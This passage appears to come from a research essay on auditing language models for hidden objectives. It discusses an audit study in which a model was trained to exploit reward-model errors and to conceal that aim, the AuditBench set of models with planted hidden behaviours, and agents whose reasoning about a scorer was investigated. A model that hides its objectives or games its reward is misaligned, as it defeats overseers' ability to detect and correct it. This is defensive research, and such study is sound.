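The theorem covers observers who see only behaviour. An auditor of a trained model may also be able to read the model's written reasoning, training data and internal activations. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in needed the agents' reasoning to find out what the agents believed about the scorer. Santos-Grueiro agrees that such evidence could in principle separate policies that look the same in tests, but he considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects a stable aim rather than a habit that holds only in the test.

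In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could uncover an objective that a language model concealed. They trained the model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, including things that reward models favour by mistake, and trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only send it prompts and read its replies, did not.

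This is encouraging, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill. The successful teams also used several kinds of evidence. The training data here contained documents describing the objective, so searching it could reveal the objective directly. An auditor can't count on finding such documents for an objective that a model picked up by accident.

*AuditBench* (2026) provides a larger set of cases, with 56 language models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and don't reveal it when asked. The auditor in its experiments was an AI system given different tools. It did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools for reading internal activations sometimes helped, but less. Access to a model's internals therefore doesn't guarantee a better audit, since the auditor also has to look for the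 right things and interpret them correctly. Researchers planted these hidden behaviours, so they could check the auditor's answers. An auditor of a newly trained model has no known answer to check against, so if it finds nothing, the model may have no hidden aim or the tools may have missed one.
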